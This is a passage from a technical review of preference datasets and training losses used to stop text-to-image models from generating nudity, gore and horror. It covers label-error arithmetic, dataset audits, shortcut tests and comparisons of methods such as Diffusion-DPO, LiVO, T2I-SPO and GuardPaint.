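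| 3. Image quality is equal | Conforming images that are usually worse, or usually better, as pictures | One side has the better quality score in more than 60% of pairs | Published, but for general preferences, not principles |
| 4. Unrelated differences are small | Shortcuts such as lighting or sharpness | A simple classifier finds the conforming image in more than 60% of new pairs | Published for the problem, not for the test |
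| 5. Categories are balanced | Kinds of harm with few examples, and missing near-misses | A category has very few prompts or no harmless near-misses | Reasonable practice |
| 6. Duplicates are removed | Prompts or images that count several times | Unintended copies remain | Reasonable practice |
| 7. Test concepts are kept apart | Test scores that reflect memorised examples | A test prompt or image also appears in the training data | Reasonable practice |

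### How much do wrong labels matter?

Suppose that a share $e$ of the pairs have reversed labels, so that the bloody face counts as conforming and the clean face as violating. If $P$ is the Bradley-Terry probability that the model gives to the clean face, the average loss is

$$-(1-e)\log P - e\log(1-P)$$

If a fraction $e$ of the pairs is reversed, the loss is lowest at $P = 1-e$, which corresponds to a score lead of $\log((1-e)/e)$. The strongest preference the data support is therefore a lead of 2.94 if 5% of the pairs are reversed, and 1.39 if 20% are. At a lead of 2.94, each reversed pair has a gradient 19 times as large as a correct pair's, so the 5% cancel out the other 95%.

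Reversed pairs also slow the start of training. When both scores are equal, every pair has equal influence on the model. Reversing 5% of the pairs therefore leaves 90% of the original effect in the right direction, and reversing 20% leaves 60%.

*ROPO* (2024) proves a more general result for DPO on language models. If training on correct labels would give a preference probability of $P$, reversing a share $e$ of the labels changes it to $P + (1-2P)e$. For example, a 90% preference falls to 74% when 20% of the labels are reversed. The same algebra applies to images, but it describes only the pattern a model learns across pairs. A large model could also memorise individual pairs, including the reversed ones.

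The practical effect may be smaller than expected from these numbers. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports an experiment that deliberately reversed some of the preference labels used to train a language model. The model's answers beat those of a reference model 48% of the time before DPO, 83% after DPO with 10% of the labels reversed, and 80% after DPO with 30% reversed. But a win rate counts narrow wins the same as clear ones, and an image model with only a weak preference for clean faces will still draw some bloody ones.

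A label can also be wrong because neither image is better than the other. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a method that corrects labels during training, therefore distinguishes correct, reversed and tied pairs. Most of the suspected errors in LiVO and CoProV2 are ties, in which neither image contains a violation. The formula for reversed labels doesn't apply to ties, but at the rates estimated earlier (about 22% of LiVO's toxicity pairs and up to half of CoProV2's), both datasets would probably fail the first check.

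### What can a sample of 400 pairs show?

To check the labels, the developer draws 400 pairs at random and shows the images to two people without the labels. Each person independently decides whether each image violates the principle, so the developer can also report their agreement as kappa. Their answers show whether a pair is correct, reversed or tied, meaning that both images violate the principle or neither does.

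If 20 of the 400 pairs are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a margin of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{400}} \approx 0.021$$

If a sample of 400 pairs contains 20 errors, the true error rate is 5%, give or take about 2 points. To be fairly sure the rate is below 5%, the developer needs to find no more than about 12 errors in the sample. Finding none would suggest a rate below about 0.75%. The size of the dataset hardly affects these figures, but halving the margin of error takes four times as many pairs. At one minute per pair, each person can check 400 pairs in less than seven hours.

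The sample has to come from the whole dataset. If a developer instead took all 30 pairs for each of 13 LiVO prompts to get 390 pairs, a single prompt that never produces blood would account for 30 errors, and the developer would learn little about the other 891 prompts. Setting a separate error limit for each category requires a larger sample, because with 133 pairs per category, the margin around a 5% error rate is almost 4 percentage points.

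If the sample contains too many errors, the developer has to check every pair, usually with judge models. One useful precaution, taken in *SafetyPairs*, is to ask the judge only about concrete details, never whether the image is safe. Another, from *ContraSafe-VL*, is to have three judge models rate the image and its accompanying text before and after editing. A pair stays in the dataset only if the majority rates one version safe and the other unsafe.

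Even so, people should look at a sample of what the judges accept. *ViPO* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used vision-language models to label a million image pairs for qualities such as aesthetics and composition. On a sample, the labels matched the majority of 18 annotators 84% of the time. If the other 16% were all reversed, they would limit the lead to about 1.7, but many were probably close calls, where a wrong label does less harm. The paper gives the average annotator's agreement with the majority as 74.7% in one place and 87.2% in another, so it is unclear whether the judges did better than a typical person.

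Helbling and colleagues found that LLaVA 1.5, an open vision-language model, made more mistakes when judging pairs whose images were more similar, as measured by CLIP. Developers who make the images in each pair nearly identical should therefore rely more on people for the labels.

Discarding doubtful pairs may do little harm. *ContraSafe-VL* trained a model that answers questions about images, and the model's average safety score rose from 87.9 with 1,000 examples to 95.9 with 20,000, but only to 96.9 with all 53,101. The larger set also reduced refusals of harmless requests from 8.9% to 6.3%. Image generators may need different amounts of data.

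### Do both images show what the prompt asked for?

LiVO's prompt for the bloody Viking warrior also mentions an axe and a forest. If the conforming image lacks the axe, its absence becomes a second possible reason for the preference. If this happens often, the model learns to prefer images that omit details from the prompt.

The developer can turn each prompt into a few questions that don't mention the violation, such as "Is there an axe?" and "Is the warrior in a forest?", and ask them about both images. A CLIP score for the whole prompt is less suitable because blood in the image also raises the score. Occasional omissions in both the conforming and violating images are mostly harmless. But if 15% of the conforming images lack a requested object and only 5% of the violating ones do, the developer should replace the faulty images before release.

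Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Path to Reconciling Quality and Safety in Text-to-Image Generation*, argue that in datasets such as CoProV2, changing "nude woman" to "woman" often changes much more of the picture than the nudity, so the model learns that a safe image may ignore instructions or look worse. The argument is plausible, but they don't test it separately from the other changes they make.

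### LibraAlign and its two scores per image

Ruan and colleagues built LibraAlign-100K to train their own variant of DPO, called T2I-SPO. It gives every training image a score for quality as well as one for safety. The dataset covers 634 harmful concepts in seven categories and has two parts:

- **LibraAlign-Coarse** contains about 90,000 pairs. GPT-4 selected harmful prompts from I2P and DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts, and several image models drew them. Each pair combines two harmful images, or a harmful image and a random safe one. GPT-4o decided which was more harmful, using four levels of severity.
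- **LibraAlign-HF** contains 10,760 pairs for training the image model. For 8,265 of them, SDXL drew a harmful image and then reworked it under a safe prompt written by GPT-4. The other 2,495 pairs show two safe images.

The title and text suggest about 100,000 pairs, but the paper's comparison of datasets lists 90,760. Only the 10,760 pairs in the HF part train the image model directly. The coarse part trains a separate model to assign each image a safety cost, which should be positive for harmful images and negative for safe ones. Early versions gave safe images very different costs, so Ruan and colleagues added a term to the loss that pulls these costs towards a common value.

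GPT-4o had to choose the more harmful image even when both had the same severity level. This provides finer distinctions, but it can turn a tie into an arbitrary label. In the coarse part, the "winner" is the more harmful image, so a developer who reuses these labels with ordinary DPO would train a model to produce harmful images. Checking even a small sample would reveal this error.

The quality score comes from PickScore, a model trained to predict which image users will choose. T2I-SPO combines the two scores as

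$$\text{quality} - 0.15 \times \text{safety cost}$$

and prefers the image with the higher result, whether or not it is the safe one. In an invented example, a painting of a nude has a quality of 21 and a cost of 2, while a clothed version has a quality of 20 and a cost of −4. The nude wins by 20.7 to 20.6. Ruan and colleagues want their method to handle such cases, and give Giorgione's *Sleeping Venus*, a Renaissance nude, as an example of art that a model trained only for safety might ruin. The formula itself can't distinguish art from pornography, though, so an attractive pornographic picture could also win. Anyone using this method should count the harmful images that end up as preferred and inspect them.

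With two scores per image, the developer can easily run the third check by counting how often the conforming image has the higher quality score. An aesthetic score that ignores the prompt is better for this than PickScore. PickScore also measures how well the image matches the prompt, so it may be higher for an image with a violation that the user requested.

### What happens when the preferred image is worse in some way?

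Li and colleagues used five automatic models to score the images in Pick-a-Pic v2, a public collection of 959,040 image pairs labelled by users' choices. The models measure popularity, aesthetics and how well the image matches the prompt. All five ranked the two images the same way in only 20.79% of the pairs. In the other 79%, the preferred image was worse on at least one score, whichever image the user had chosen. Some of this disagreement must come from errors in the automatic scores, but 21% is low given that five random rankings would all agree 6% of the time.

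Ordinary DPO learned little from these pairs about drawing the right objects. On GenEval, a test of whether images contain the requested objects, colours and numbers, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 42.3 before training and 43.0 afterwards. Li and colleagues then changed the loss to

$$-\log P + \alpha(1-P)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the label. With $\alpha = 8$, the best value they found, a pair at $P = 0.5$ has five times its usual effect, while one that the model firmly ranks against the label gains almost nothing. GenEval rose to 49.9.

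The extra term no longer helped when Li and colleagues trained on their own million pairs. They conclude that good data make a special loss unnecessary, and suggest that the best value of $\alpha$ can show what is wrong with a dataset. However, their pairs also came from newer generators, and they first trained the model on the preferred images alone, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the conflicts. Finding the best $\alpha$ also takes several training runs, so it is a poor substitute for an audit.

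Removing the conflicting pairs can help too, but the choice of filter matters. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) compares three filters on the 511,840 labelled pairs of Pick-a-Pic v1. The filtered pairs trained a scoring model, which then guided the training of Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Pairs kept | Number of pairs | Aesthetic score | GenEval |
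|---|---|---|---|
| All | 511,840 | 5.77 | 45.7 |
| Preferred image no worse on aesthetics or prompt match | 101,573 | 6.39 | 45.8 |
| Slightly lower aesthetics allowed | 168,539 | 5.95 | 48.4 |
| Much lower aesthetics allowed | 201,885 | 5.75 | 48.6 |

Training on the most strictly filtered pairs produced the most attractive images but hardly improved how well they matched the prompt. The filter had removed every pair in which the less attractive image won, so attractiveness reliably predicted the label.

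In a dataset about a principle, such as one on nudity or blood, image quality should favour neither side, although in a general preference dataset it makes sense for the preferred image to be better in every respect. A pair is still labelled correctly if the preferred, clean face is slightly blurrier than the bloody one, and such pairs do little damage if the bloody face is blurrier equally often.

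### A test for shortcuts

A simple classifier can show whether the conforming images have something in common besides following the principle:

1. For each image, measure features that have nothing to do with the principle, such as brightness, contrast, sharpness and the amount of fine noise.
2. Put the images of each pair in random order and subtract the second image's measurements from the first's.
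3. Train a classifier, for example a logistic regression, to predict from these differences which image is conforming. Use the pairs from 80% of the prompts.
4. Test it on the pairs from the other 20%.

The classifier should be right about half the time. With 1,000 test pairs, chance alone can easily move the result by 3 points, so 52% is no cause for concern, but 60% is a clear warning. A shortcut is more serious the more it can lower the Bradley-Terry loss. A clue that is right in 60% of the pairs can lower the loss by 3% on its own, and one that is right in 75% can lower it by 19%.

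Some features are harder to classify as unrelated to the principle. Conforming images in a dataset about blood should contain less red, so a classifier that uses colour may be detecting the blood. The developer can cover the bloody area in one image and the same area in the other, then measure colour only in the rest. The developer should also test each category separately, because if the conforming image is usually brighter for horror and darker for nudity, the two patterns can cancel out in the full dataset.

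A good result doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the classifier can only use the features it receives. To make some of their pairs, Li and colleagues had a vision-language model change one to three of 25 attributes in a prompt, including weather, season, camera angle, pose, clothing and age. Any of these could also be a shortcut, so a judge model could compare the two sides of a dataset on each. For example, if the people in the conforming images are consistently younger, brightness and sharpness might not reveal it.

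There is some published evidence that models pick up such patterns. *VisionReward* (2024) analyses 10,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic on 18 aspects of the images and finds that the preferred images differ systematically on several. SDXL also showed biases on several aspects after DPO training on Pick-a-Pic. This fits the concern about shortcuts, although the pairs reflected general preferences rather than a stated principle.

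Li and colleagues also tested an extreme case in which they kept the preferred images but replaced each dispreferred image with a largely unrelated one from another pair. The model quickly became overconfident and learned to reproduce the preferred images instead of the finer differences. A picture of a bloody face paired with one of a clean kitchen would have the same weakness.

When the test finds a shortcut, the developer can remove pairs until the feature no longer predicts the label, or make new pairs. *ContraSafe-VL* tries to prevent shortcuts by editing some unsafe images into safe ones and some safe images into unsafe ones, so that both safe and unsafe images contain traces of editing. *ContraSafe-VL* doesn't test whether this works. The edited unsafe images may also be of lower quality, given the earlier finding that edits from unsafe to safe look more realistic than edits from safe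 to unsafe.

### Harmless near-misses

A dataset about nudity might contain thousands of pairs in which the violating image shows bare skin and the conforming image shows clothes. A model can get every label right by avoiding bare skin, but it will then also cover up a breastfeeding mother. Matching the two images in each pair more closely doesn't solve this, because avoiding bare skin still gives the right answer for every pair.

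The dataset needs near-misses, which are acceptable images that resemble violations. For the prompt "a mother breastfeeding on a park bench", the preferred image could show her breastfeeding, and the dispreferred one could show her with a bottle. Both would be labelled acceptable under the principle, and the first would be preferred only because it matches the prompt. Similar pairs could show a surgeon operating or a wounded soldier in a war photograph, so that the model doesn't learn to remove all blood.

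The written principle has to allow the near-misses that the dataset labels acceptable. A breastfeeding or medical picture with that label would contradict "nudity is inappropriate" but not "sexual nudity is inappropriate". Writing the near-misses can therefore expose a vague principle before anyone trains a model on it.

*OVERT* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether image models refuse too much, shows one way to get suitable prompts. It contains 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky and 1,785 unsafe ones, in nine categories. The prompts were generated automatically, so a developer could produce similar ones for training. The benchmark doesn't show how many harmless prompts that look risky a training set needs. Setting aside at least 100 of them per category for testing would measure the model's failure rate to within about 10 percentage points.

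Ordinary harmless images can't replace near-misses. The 2,495 safe pairs in LibraAlign-HF come from Pick-a-Pic and help preserve image quality, but a picture of a cat doesn't teach the model to distinguish medical nudity from pornography.

### Category balance

The developer should count prompts as well as pairs in each category. Li and colleagues gave each of their five categories 200,000 pairs because they expected random collection to produce too many simple examples. They didn't compare the balanced dataset with an unbalanced version.

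Imbalance between categories doesn't always cause obvious gaps. *ContraSafe-VL* has 9,791 unsafe examples of violence and physical harm but only 689 about privacy, yet models trained on it scored higher on safety than models trained on other datasets in all six categories of one benchmark, including privacy. A small category is therefore mainly a reason to test it separately. A category without near-misses is a more serious problem, because the data contain no example of where the model should stop.

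### Duplicates and test prompts

Duplicates give some examples more weight than the developer intended, and they are easy to overlook. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) found 26 repeated prompts in the HPSv2 benchmark, a standard test set with four categories of 800 prompts each. The anime category had only 781 different prompts. Twenty-six repeats are too few to change most results, but a dataset generated by a language model may contain many more.

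A program can find duplicate prompts by ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and image fingerprints can find copies that differ only in size or compression. Finding near-copies such as "a bloody warrior" and "a warrior covered in blood" requires comparing their meanings. Some repetition is deliberate, as with LiVO's 30 pairs per prompt. The developer can keep these pairs but should put all 30 together in either the training or the test data.

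Overlap with a public benchmark is another risk. Ruan and colleagues took some of LibraAlign's prompts from I2P and then tested T2I-SPO on I2P, so its good scores there may partly reflect familiar prompts. Their main text doesn't mention removing the training prompts from the test. LiVO's toxicity test prompts are also variations on its training prompts. *ContraSafe-VL* is more open about overlap and reports that three test images from one benchmark appear in its training data with different text.

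A test can show that a model has learned the principle only if the training data excludes related concepts as well as identical prompts. If "zombie" is a test concept, the training data shouldn't contain "undead gamer" or "walking corpse" either. The safest approach is to group related concepts and set aside whole groups for testing before anyone writes the prompts.

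## What does training do with the violating image?

Training on a pair lowers the denoising error on the conforming image and raises it on the violating one. For the zombie and the ordinary man, the model gets better at predicting the noise in the man's portrait and worse at predicting it in the zombie's. Ordinary training only minimizes error. Raising the error on the zombie's portrait makes the model less likely to draw zombies, but it can also ruin pictures the model should still be able to draw.

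### The Diffusion-DPO loss

Bram Wallace and colleagues adapted DPO to image generators, and both AlignGuard and DUO build on their version, Diffusion-DPO. It starts from how much the error on each image has changed since training began:

$$d_w = L_\theta(x, y_w) - L_r(x, y_w), \qquad d_l = L_\theta(x, y_l) - L_r(x, y_l)$$

$L_\theta$ is the denoising error of the model in training and $L_r$ that of the frozen reference model. A negative $d_w$ means that the model has improved on the conforming image, and a positive $d_l$ means that it has got worse on the violating one. The loss for the pair is

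$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d_l - d_w)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The expression $\beta(d_l - d_w)$ is the conforming image's score lead, and $\sigma$ converts it into the Bradley-Terry probability $P$ that this image wins.

Subtracting the reference model's error matters because some pictures are harder to denoise than others. Suppose that before training, the error is 0.30 for the zombie, because of its torn clothes, and 0.20 for the man in his plain jacket. With $\beta$ at 100, the raw errors would already favor the man by 10, leaving the model almost nothing to learn. The subtraction starts both images at zero.

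At each step, the program picks a random noise level, adds noise to both images and has both models predict it. Suppose both errors are 0.200, so the lead is 0, $P$ is 50% and the loss is 0.69. The loss pushes the man's error down and the zombie's up, each with a strength of $\beta(1-P)$, or 50. If the step changes the errors to 0.199 and 0.202, the lead becomes 100 × (0.001 + 0.002) = 0.3. $P$ rises to 57%, the loss falls to 0.55 and the push weakens to 43. At a lead of 3, the push is down to about 5, though it never quite reaches zero.

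### Why raising an error is risky

An error can't fall below zero, and in practice it stays well above zero because no model can predict random noise perfectly. But it has no upper limit, so once the model can hardly improve on the image of the ordinary man, it can still widen the gap between the two errors by getting worse on the image of the zombie.

The loss can fall even when the model gets worse at both images. If the man's error rises from 0.20 to 0.25 and the zombie's from 0.20 to 0.28, the lead is 0.03, and the loss is the same as when the man's error falls to 0.19 and the zombie's rises to 0.22. Diffusion-DPO therefore can't distinguish a model that has learned to avoid zombies from one that is forgetting how to draw portraits, as long as it forgets zombies faster.

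The harmless content that the two images share is especially vulnerable because the denoising error is an average over the whole picture. If the zombie's face fills a fifth of the picture, the model can raise the average by 0.02 either by raising the error on the face by 0.10 or by raising the error everywhere by 0.02, including on the jacket and the wall.

If both images contain the same jacket and wall, getting worse at drawing them raises the model's error on both images equally, so the gap between the errors doesn't change. Training then doesn't reward the model for getting worse at the shared content, but it doesn't penalize it either. If the pair is badly matched, with the zombie in a cellar in the violating image and the man in a garden in the conforming one, training rewards the model for getting worse at drawing cellars.

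Such damage can spread beyond the pairs. When DUO made a model forget Angelina Jolie, other celebrities also became much harder to recognise. Patel and colleagues point out that a preference loss alone does not explicitly constrain concepts outside the pairs, so their method adds a retention term that penalises changes in how the model handles other content.

### LiVO's encoder and its margins

LiVO limits the damage partly by training only the encoder for the principle. This value encoder starts as a copy of the CLIP text encoder and receives both the prompt and the principle. Training takes 15,000 steps with eight records each, or about 1.4 passes through the dataset. The reference model is Stable Diffusion with the prompt alone, so $d_w$ and $d_l$ measure the effect of adding the principle.

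Wang and colleagues also replace the Diffusion-DPO formula with a loss that has a separate stopping point for each image:

$$\max(0,\ \gamma_1 + \beta d_w) + \max(0,\ \gamma_2 - \alpha d_l)$$

They set $\beta$ to 1,000, $\alpha$ to 500, and the margins $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ to 1.0 and 0.5. Before training, the changes in error, $d_w$ and $d_l$, are both zero, so the loss is 1.5. The conforming term vanishes once the error on the conforming image has fallen by 0.001, because $1.0 + 1000\,d_w$ is then zero. The violating term vanishes once the error on the violating image has risen by 0.001, because $0.5 - 500\,d_l$ is then zero.

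If both errors start at 0.2000, and the error on the man's image falls to 0.1995 while the error on the zombie's rises to 0.2004, the conforming term is 0.5 and the violating term is 0.3. When the errors reach 0.1990 and 0.2010, both terms are zero and this pair no longer changes the encoder.

Keeping the terms separate also closes the loophole in Diffusion-DPO. If the error rises to 0.25 on the man's portrait and 0.28 on the zombie, the violating term is zero, but the conforming term is 1 + 1000 × 0.05 = 51, so the loss strongly favors reducing the error on the man's portrait. However, if training on other pairs raises the zombie's error to 0.28, the margin keeps the violating term at zero, so that term does not bring the error back down.

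A larger $\gamma_2$ removes more harmful content but costs image quality, while a larger $\gamma_1$ improves conformity and slows training. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a moderate $\gamma_1$ and a small $\gamma_2$ worked best. (They write that "a too small" error on the violating image makes the model forget everything. Judging by their formula, they mean too large.)

### What happened without the margins

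Wang and colleagues tested the margins by removing them and training on $\beta d_w - \alpha d_l$ alone. For the toxicity prompts, the results were:

| Training | Toxicity score (lower is better) | FID from the original model's images | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 82.10 | – | 29.83 |
| LiVO without margins | 31.78 | 241.08 | 7.83 |
| LiVO | 24.24 | 45.65 | 24.11 |

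Some increase in FID is desirable here, because removing blood from a picture of a bloody warrior has to change the picture. But a CLIP score of 7.83 means the images had almost nothing to do with the prompts. Their toxicity score was also higher than with margins, so they were no safer by this measure. The network that predicts the noise was frozen throughout, so changing the text encoder alone can ruin the images.

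Without margins, the loss can keep falling forever while the model gets worse at both images, as long as its error on the violating image rises more than twice as fast as its error on the conforming image. The conforming image's error has a weight of 1,000 and the violating image's has a weight of 500, so a rise of 0.03 in the violating image's error offsets a rise of up to 0.015 in the conforming image's.

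Image quality fell much less on the bias half of the data, with an FID of 47 without margins and 13 with them. This may be because its paired images look alike. It is hard to raise the error on portraits of male doctors without also raising it on portraits of female doctors, whereas bloody and clean scenes are easier to tell apart.

This ablation is strong evidence that LiVO needs its margins, but weaker evidence against Diffusion-DPO, whose loss flattens as the lead grows. Wang and colleagues derive their loss from DPO by replacing $-\log\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the lead, with the lower bound $-z/2$. At a lead of 3, the DPO loss is 0.05, so widening the lead further can reduce it by at most 0.05. The lower bound is −1.5 at that point and falls to −5 at a lead of 10. The replacement therefore removes the flattening, and the margins put a limit back in.

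The next table compares how strongly each of the three losses still pushes on the violating image, as a share of its initial strength. It assumes that the error on the conforming image stays the same and that Diffusion-DPO also uses a $\beta$ of 1,000.

| Rise in the violating image's error | Diffusion-DPO | LiVO without margins | LiVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 54% | 100% | 0% |
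| 0.003 | 9% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.010 | 0.01% | 100% | 0% |

Under these assumptions, Diffusion-DPO also nearly stops raising the error on the violating image. It continues if the error on the conforming image rises too, because the conforming image's lead over the violating one then stays small.

### Is DPO unsuited to image models?

Wang and colleagues conclude from their comparison that alignment methods for language models, DPO in particular, don't suit image models. Their DPO baseline, however, isn't Diffusion-DPO. They took the formula for language models and put denoising errors where the probabilities had been:

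$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{L_r(x,y_w)}{L_\theta(x,y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{L_r(x,y_l)}{L_\theta(x,y_l)}\right)$$

This baseline takes one logarithm too many. Under the usual assumption that a diffusion model's predictions follow a normal distribution, the squared error already corresponds to a negative log-probability, so Diffusion-DPO subtracts one error from another. With the extra logarithm, a small change in the error counts ten times as much when the error is 0.02 as when it is 0.20. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline has a "mismatched scale" and give this as a reason for their own loss. They mention Diffusion-DPO as related work but don't include it in the comparison.

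Even this flawed baseline helped against toxic content. A judge model flagged 5% of its images for nudity, 6% for blood and 3% for horror, compared with 12%, 2% and 1% for LiVO. But the baseline's image quality suffered, with an FID of 61 and a CLIP score of 20.4. It also did badly on social bias, reducing the gap between the shares of men and women only from 56 to 47 points, while LiVO reduced it to 34.

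Wang and colleagues also tried the DPO baseline with different weights for the two images. On the toxicity prompts, the reweighted version's FID of 33.17 and CLIP score of 25.76 were both better than LiVO's, but its toxicity score of 35.84 was worse than LiVO's 24.24. On these prompts, it seems to make a different compromise between safety and fidelity, although Wang and colleagues describe it as inferior to LiVO. LiVO was clearly faster, reaching its best toxicity results in about 3,000 steps, while the unweighted DPO baseline needed 12,000 to peak.

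AlignGuard is direct evidence against the general claim. Liu and colleagues use the Diffusion-DPO loss without margins, and for each pair they add the loss under the unsafe prompt to the loss under the safe one. They report that their models produce much less harmful content and still follow safe prompts.

Their first attempts also had problems as the number of harmful concepts grew, so they trained one add-on per category. To merge the add-ons, they run a sample of unsafe prompts through each of them and record which one responds most strongly at each neuron. The merged version takes each neuron's weights from the add-on that most often responded most strongly there. This assumes that different neurons handle, for example, violence and nudity, so that removing one kind of harm interferes little with removing another.

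AlignGuard and LiVO trained different parts of the model on different data, so AlignGuard's success doesn't prove that Diffusion-DPO is better than LiVO's loss. A fair test would train the same value encoder on the same 86,030 records with each loss. For now, the evidence supports LiVO's margins but not the claim that DPO is unsuitable for image models.

### Training on conforming images alone

The safest way to avoid damage from the violating image is to leave it out. Wang and colleagues trained the same value encoder on only the conforming images, using the ordinary denoising error. This loss can't fall below zero, so training can't reduce it by making the model worse at anything.

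After a short training run on a text encoder using only conforming images, a judge model still flagged 8% of the generated images for blood, compared with 2% for LiVO. In principle, conforming images should be enough, because a model that had learned to reproduce them perfectly would never draw blood, but a short run falls well short of that. The method worked well for horror but poorly for nudity. Its CLIP score was 26.2, about two points higher than LiVO's, so it kept more of what the prompts asked for.

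A developer could therefore start with conforming images and add violating ones only for categories where conforming images aren't enough. For LiVO, that category would be nudity. Wang and colleagues didn't test this combination.

### Single images with a label

Other methods train on the violating images without pairing each one with a safe image for the same prompt. Each image needs only a label, safe or unsafe. For example, KTO uses a loss function based on Kahneman and Tversky's theory of how people weigh gains against losses, and BCO (binary classifier optimization) treats the task as sorting images into two classes.

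Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026) argue in *GuardPaint* for labelling images individually rather than in pairs. GuardPaint checks a picture as it forms and repaints any region that looks unsafe, using a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained to replace nudity or violence with something harmless. They reject DPO because creating a preference pair for every prompt requires human judgement or an expensive model, whereas their existing classifier can label single images. They also want training to penalise missed violations more than unnecessary repairs.

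The cost argument is weaker for datasets like CoProV2, whose pairs come from an automatic pipeline. But single labels would still help when a supposedly violating image turns out to be harmless. A judge model can relabel that image as safe, so it remains useful, whereas in a pair it produces a meaningless comparison.

In GuardPaint's version of BCO, the reward for an image is $g = L_r - L_\theta$, the amount by which the trained model reconstructs the repainted region better than the reference model. The loss is

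$$\log\left(1 + e^{-s\beta(g - \delta)}\right)$$

where $s$ is +1 for a safe image and −1 for an unsafe one, and $\beta$ is 50. The baseline $\delta$ follows the midpoint between the average rewards of the two classes. Suppose the average is 0.02 for safe images and −0.01 for unsafe ones, which makes $\delta$ 0.005. A typical image of either class is then 0.015 on the correct side of the baseline, and its loss is 0.39, down from 0.69 for an image exactly on it. Dhoot and colleagues multiply the loss by 5 for nudity and by 12 for violence.

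The baseline serves as the point of comparison, as the partner image does in DPO, but it is less precise. An unsafe picture of a man in a dark alley is now compared with the average safe picture, which may well be brighter and have no people in it. Shared features therefore no longer cancel out, although cancelling them is the main reason for building pairs.

### Blue patches and smudged hands

Dhoot and colleagues report that when they first trained with KTO, the model learned to fill the unsafe region with uniform blue. The patches contained no nudity, so they counted as a success by the measure used in training. Updating the reference model during training made matters worse, because it copied the trained model's mistakes. Extra losses that held the picture close to the original got rid of the blue patches, but the model began to smudge hands and feet instead.

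They attribute part of the failure to a weak signal. They estimate that the error differed by about 0.01 between safe and unsafe images, while random noise alone caused it to vary by about 0.1. After 500 steps, KTO still gave safe and unsafe images nearly the same score.

BCO eventually worked, but only with several supports:

- **Fine-tuning on safe repairs came first.** Without it, the model went straight to smudging and never recovered.
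- **A penalty limited how far the result could drift from the reference model's.** It is zero up to a squared difference of 0.02 and then grows with the square of the excess. A difference of 0.05 costs 0.0009, and one of 0.10 costs 0.0064.
- **Another loss protected the background.** It applied only to safe images and only outside the repainted region.
- **A cap was meant to stop the model from gaining ever more by destroying unsafe regions.** The published formula limits only large positive rewards, though, and destroying a region makes the reward strongly negative. It is therefore doubtful that the cap worked as intended.

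Smudging was the main effect until about step 1,000 of the final run. The drift penalty for smudging then became too high, and at about step 1,500 the model began to paint clothes over naked bodies.

This is the clearest illustration that a violating image can't teach a model what to draw instead. Raising the model's error on the image moves it away from nudity, but a blue patch is as far from nudity as a coat. Dhoot and colleagues make the same point when they explain why fine-tuning has to come first. Their method was supposed to work without pairs, but its fine-tuning set contained about 2,000 unsafe images, each paired with an approved safe version and the original unsafe prompt.

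GuardPaint's results may not fully apply to text-to-image models. Its model repaints one region of an existing picture, so the surroundings limit what can go wrong in a way they can't when a model draws the whole image. The case for single labels also rests on the cost of data and the failures of KTO, without a direct comparison with DPO.

### Models that need only a few steps

The formulas so far are for ordinary diffusion models, which use many denoising steps. Distilled models use only a few and fix the composition almost immediately. Patel and colleagues found that Diffusion-DPO was much less effective at removing unwanted content from these models, even with the same pairs.

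They trace this to what the noise error measures. An ordinary diffusion model's noise prediction implies a prediction of the finished image, and the squared error of the image prediction is $(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t$ times that of the noise prediction, so raising one raises the other. At $\alpha_t = 0.16$, for example, the factor is 5.25.

Some distilled models calculate the finished image differently, as a weighted sum of the noisy input and the clean image implied by the noise prediction. If the weights were 0.1 and 0.9, for example, even a perfect noise prediction would leave some noise in the result. The noise error would then no longer measure how well the model reproduces the image. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Patel and colleagues also tried the error in the finished image directly, and that didn't work well either.

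Their method, CePU, therefore replaces the noise error in the DPO formula with a consistency error. A few-step model should predict nearly the same finished picture from two neighbouring noise levels, and the consistency error is the squared difference between the two predictions. Training makes these predictions agree more closely for the image of the clothed woman and less closely for the image of the naked one, so the model has trouble converging on the naked image in its few steps.

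The replacement is only approximate. The differences between neighbouring predictions add up to the total error in the finished image, but they can cancel out. If one difference is 0.3 and the next is −0.2, the total error is 0.1 and its square is 0.01, while the squared differences add up to 0.13. A model could therefore become much less consistent on a violating image and still draw it. Patel and colleagues leave out the terms that would account for this, because calculating them requires many noise levels at once, and they call the result a heuristic without a guarantee.

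Their own experiments also weaken the claim that older methods fail on few-step models. In the DreamShaper tests described earlier, DUO removed most of the nudity and completely removed the target celebrity from a distilled model. Its main weakness was that it also harmed other people's faces.

The practical case for training the distilled model directly is strong. Patel and colleagues report that CePU takes about 15 minutes on one graphics card and works about as well as cleaning the original model and distilling it again. Distillation alone took 32 GPU-hours for one published method and about 2,600 for another. A developer who cleans only the original model also can't be sure the change will carry over to the distilled version.

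## Do models trained on these pairs avoid harm, and at what cost?

Models trained on these pairs produce far fewer images that violate the principle when the test prompts resemble the training prompts. There is less evidence on indirect prompts, harmless requests that look risky, and newer models.

### LiVO on Stable Diffusion 1.5

Wang and colleagues tested LiVO on 817 toxic prompts, with up to 50 images per prompt. They compared it with their DPO baseline and with two methods that need no pairs. Concept Ablation fine-tunes the image model on harmless pictures, and Unified Concept Editing (UCE) directly edits the weights that connect the prompt to the image. The first three columns give the share of images that a judge model flagged.

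| Method | Nudity | Blood | Horror | FID from the original model's images | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 91.44% | 64.30% | 77.38% | – | 29.83 |
| UCE | 35.27% | 26.47% | 15.08% | 16.81 | 27.06 |
| Concept Ablation | 4.30% | 1.95% | 7.27% | 54.49 | 24.45 |
| DPO baseline | 5.13% | 6.24% | 3.11% | 60.99 | 20.37 |
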